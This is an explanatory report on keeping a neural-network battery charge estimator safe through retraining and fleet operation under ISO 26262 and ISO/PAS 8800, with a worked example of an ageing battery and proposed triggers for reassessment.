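A United Nations forum adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed the regulation, which sets core technical requirements and covers the whole life of the product. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China followed in August with a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires manufacturers to improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and to carry out simulation, field and road tests. It covers cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over (Level 3), and cars that need no driver within set limits (Level 4).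 Neither announcement mentions safety cases or outside audits, so manufacturers must check the legal texts to see whether either is required. Who checks compliance depends on the country. In the European Union an authority approves new types of vehicle, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own. Neither set of rules applies to a battery estimator in a car that a person drives.

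### Which evidence survives retraining

After a change, developers following ISO 26262 carry out an impact analysis to identify the affected parts, then repeat the safety work only for those. For example, if engineers lower the monitor's voltage limit from 4.20 to 4.15 volts, they can find every line of code that uses the limit and rerun the tests for those lines.

For the battery network, the same method can give a misleading result. Retraining looks like a small adjustment because it replaces one data file and leaves the code and its interfaces unchanged. Kugler Maag Cie consider a single final assessment sufficient when developers only calibrate an existing product for a new vehicle. But retraining can change all 17,408 numbers in the network's LSTM layer, and therefore every estimate. Retraining only the last layer can also change every estimate, because every estimate passes through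 that layer.

An impact analysis can still save work if the developers treat the whole network as the changed part:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and ASIL | Still valid, unless the car will charge its cells differently |
| Tests of the cells' safe limits | Still valid |
| Tests of the monitor | Still valid if it does not use the network's estimate |
| Review and coverage of the inference code | Still valid if the code is unchanged |
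| Dataset analysis | Repeat for the new data and for the changed mix |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat |
| Comparison of the original and converted networks | Repeat |
| Performance tests | Repeat for every combination of conditions |
| List of known insufficiencies | Rewrite |

Repeating the performance tests need not take long. Twelve thousand eight-hour recordings produce about 1.15 million estimates, which a computer can calculate in 20 minutes at a millisecond each. Two networks with the same average error can fail in different sessions, so the developers should also compare the old and new networks session by session and investigate every case in which the new estimate is clearly lower.

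Fresh verification data cost more than computing time, so a carmaker that expects to retrain every year should budget for new charging sessions from the start.

Kugler Maag Cie say that ISO 26262 requires a positive assessment report for each release for production at ASIL C and D. A carmaker should apply the same rule when it sends a retrained network to cars it has already sold, because the owners face the same hazard.

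### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires after release

ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on measures during operation. According to its headings, developers plan for operation, collect field data, evaluate the risks those data reveal and take countermeasures. If they retrain the model, they must validate and approve it again before deploying it. The clause also calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, so a carmaker has to reconsider its reasons for trusting the network even if it has changed nothing.

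Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the main obligations. A company must have defined processes for maintaining safety in operation and a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and it must re-approve any modified AI system before putting it back into service. If an engineer corrects the battery model's weights, the company needs a new approval before sending them to 100,000 cars.

Some of this work has to start during development. According to Hawkins, developers are required to identify AI safety requirements that support the measures used in operation. For example, the carmaker can compare estimates with the battery's resting voltage only if the car stores both values and sends them to the carmaker. If the developers leave this out of the design, the carmaker may be unable to obtain the data later.

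*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposed more detailed instructions for field observation five years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. The instructions should specify which data the company processes, when and how often, and who processes it. The monitoring should detect outdated models, for instance by finding readings unlike the training data, and should be closely linked to change management. In the paper's example, a lane detector's training data lacked motorways in winter. Its runtime monitor could not recognise winter conditions either, so the car would not have detected the gap.

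A model can also become outdated because the rules change. The paper mentions new legislation that requires additional test cases and so leads to retraining. Similarly, a new regulation on battery fires could reduce the permitted error even if the network and cells behaved as before.

Best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage, according to NIST, the US standards institute. A specification from the European standards organisation ETSI treats change as normal and calls for repeated measurements and automated evidence collection, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. This approach would suit the battery tests, which a computer could rerun for each new network. Rerunning them would not show whether they cover the right conditions.

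### An ageing battery

Suppose the developers trained the network only on new cells with a resistance of 2 milliohms. Some years later, a cell's resistance has risen to 3 milliohms. During a fast charge at 50 amperes, the current raises the measured voltage by 0.15 volts instead of 0.10. The network interprets the extra 0.05 volts as additional charge. If the resting voltage changes by 8 millivolts per percentage point, the estimate is

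0.05 ÷ 0.008 ≈ 6 points too high.

The controller then stops charging at a true charge of about 94 per cent. When the car draws 50 amperes while driving, the estimate is instead about six points too low. Neither error overcharges a parked car, but a low estimate could let the car recover too much energy on a long descent when the battery is nearly full.

A range check on the readings would not detect this drift, because the voltage, current and temperature all stay within their permitted limits. The carmaker can detect it by comparing the network's estimates with those from the resting voltage. If these differences have a standard deviation of about two points across cars, the average for 100 cars of similar age has a standard error of 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2 points, so a drift of one point would be easy to see. The carmaker must group the cars by age, because if only a tenth of the fleet has drifted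 by six points, the overall average changes by 0.6 points.

Drivers complain that their batteries never fill, so the developers retrain the network with data from aged cells. This is where the danger arises. Age and resistance are not among the network's inputs, and the readings reveal almost nothing about resistance while the current is steady. The network therefore cannot tell an aged cell from a new one with about six points more charge. What it learns depends on the mix of training data:

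| Training data | Estimate for a new cell | Estimate for an aged cell |
|---|---|---|
| New cells only | Correct | 6 points too high |
| Equal numbers of both | 3 points too low | 3 points too high |
| Aged cells only | 6 points too low | Correct |

If half the test sessions use new cells and half use aged ones, all three networks have the same average error of three points. But the network trained only on aged cells exceeds the five-point limit in every new car that charges at 50 amperes. The original network, which caused the complaints, is the safest of the three against overcharging.

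A better solution is to measure the resistance. When the charging current rises suddenly by 50 amperes and the voltage jumps by 0.15 volts, ordinary code can calculate 0.15 ÷ 50 = 3 milliohms. The code can then subtract the extra 0.05 volts from the reading before passing it to the network. The network's weights stay the same, so most of the earlier evidence remains valid, and engineers can review the correction line by line.

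The developers still have to test the corrected system with aged cells. If the code calculated 4 milliohms instead of 3, it would subtract 0.10 volts, and the estimate would be about six points too low. The correction therefore needs the same rating as the estimate, ASIL C.

### Triggers for a new assessment

A carmaker could use the following triggers for the battery estimator. The figures are proposals, and each project would have to justify its own:

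| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Repeat all evidence about the network and obtain a new approval |
| A new type of cell or a higher charging current | Start again from the definition of permitted inputs, and review the hazard analysis |
| An average drift of more than 2 points in any age group | Investigate the cause and re-evaluate the assurance argument |
| More than one session in 200 with an estimate over 5 points too low, in any combination of temperature and age | Restrict charging in those conditions and reassess the estimator |
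| Twice the usual number of interventions by the monitor | Investigate the network, the sensors and the monitor |
| The first cars approach an age that the tests did not cover | Complete the tests, or have the software restrict charging |
| A year since the last review | Re-evaluate the assurance argument, even if nothing has changed |

The monitor's interventions are especially useful because the carmaker can count them without knowing the true charge. If 100,000 cars charge once a day and the monitor intervenes in one session in 1,000, the carmaker will see about 100 interventions a day. Random variation would usually change that count by no more than 20, so a rise to 200 would stand out within a day. The count misses any dangerous reading that the monitor fails to detect, so the carmaker also needs the comparison with resting voltage.

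Retraining and reassessing a network can take months, so the carmaker also needs an immediate response. It could set the cars to stop charging when the estimate reaches 90 per cent instead of 100, which would add ten points of safety margin. Drivers would lose some range, but the developers would have time to find the cause. The carmaker should test this restriction and have it assessed before the first release.

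Chinese and US experts are leading a new international standard that may eventually provide common figures. 王 reports that it will set quantitative indicators and cover operational monitoring. Until then, the assessor should agree the triggers with the carmaker before recommending acceptance. If the carmaker waits until the fleet data look bad, it will choose its limits when it has the strongest reason to set them too high.
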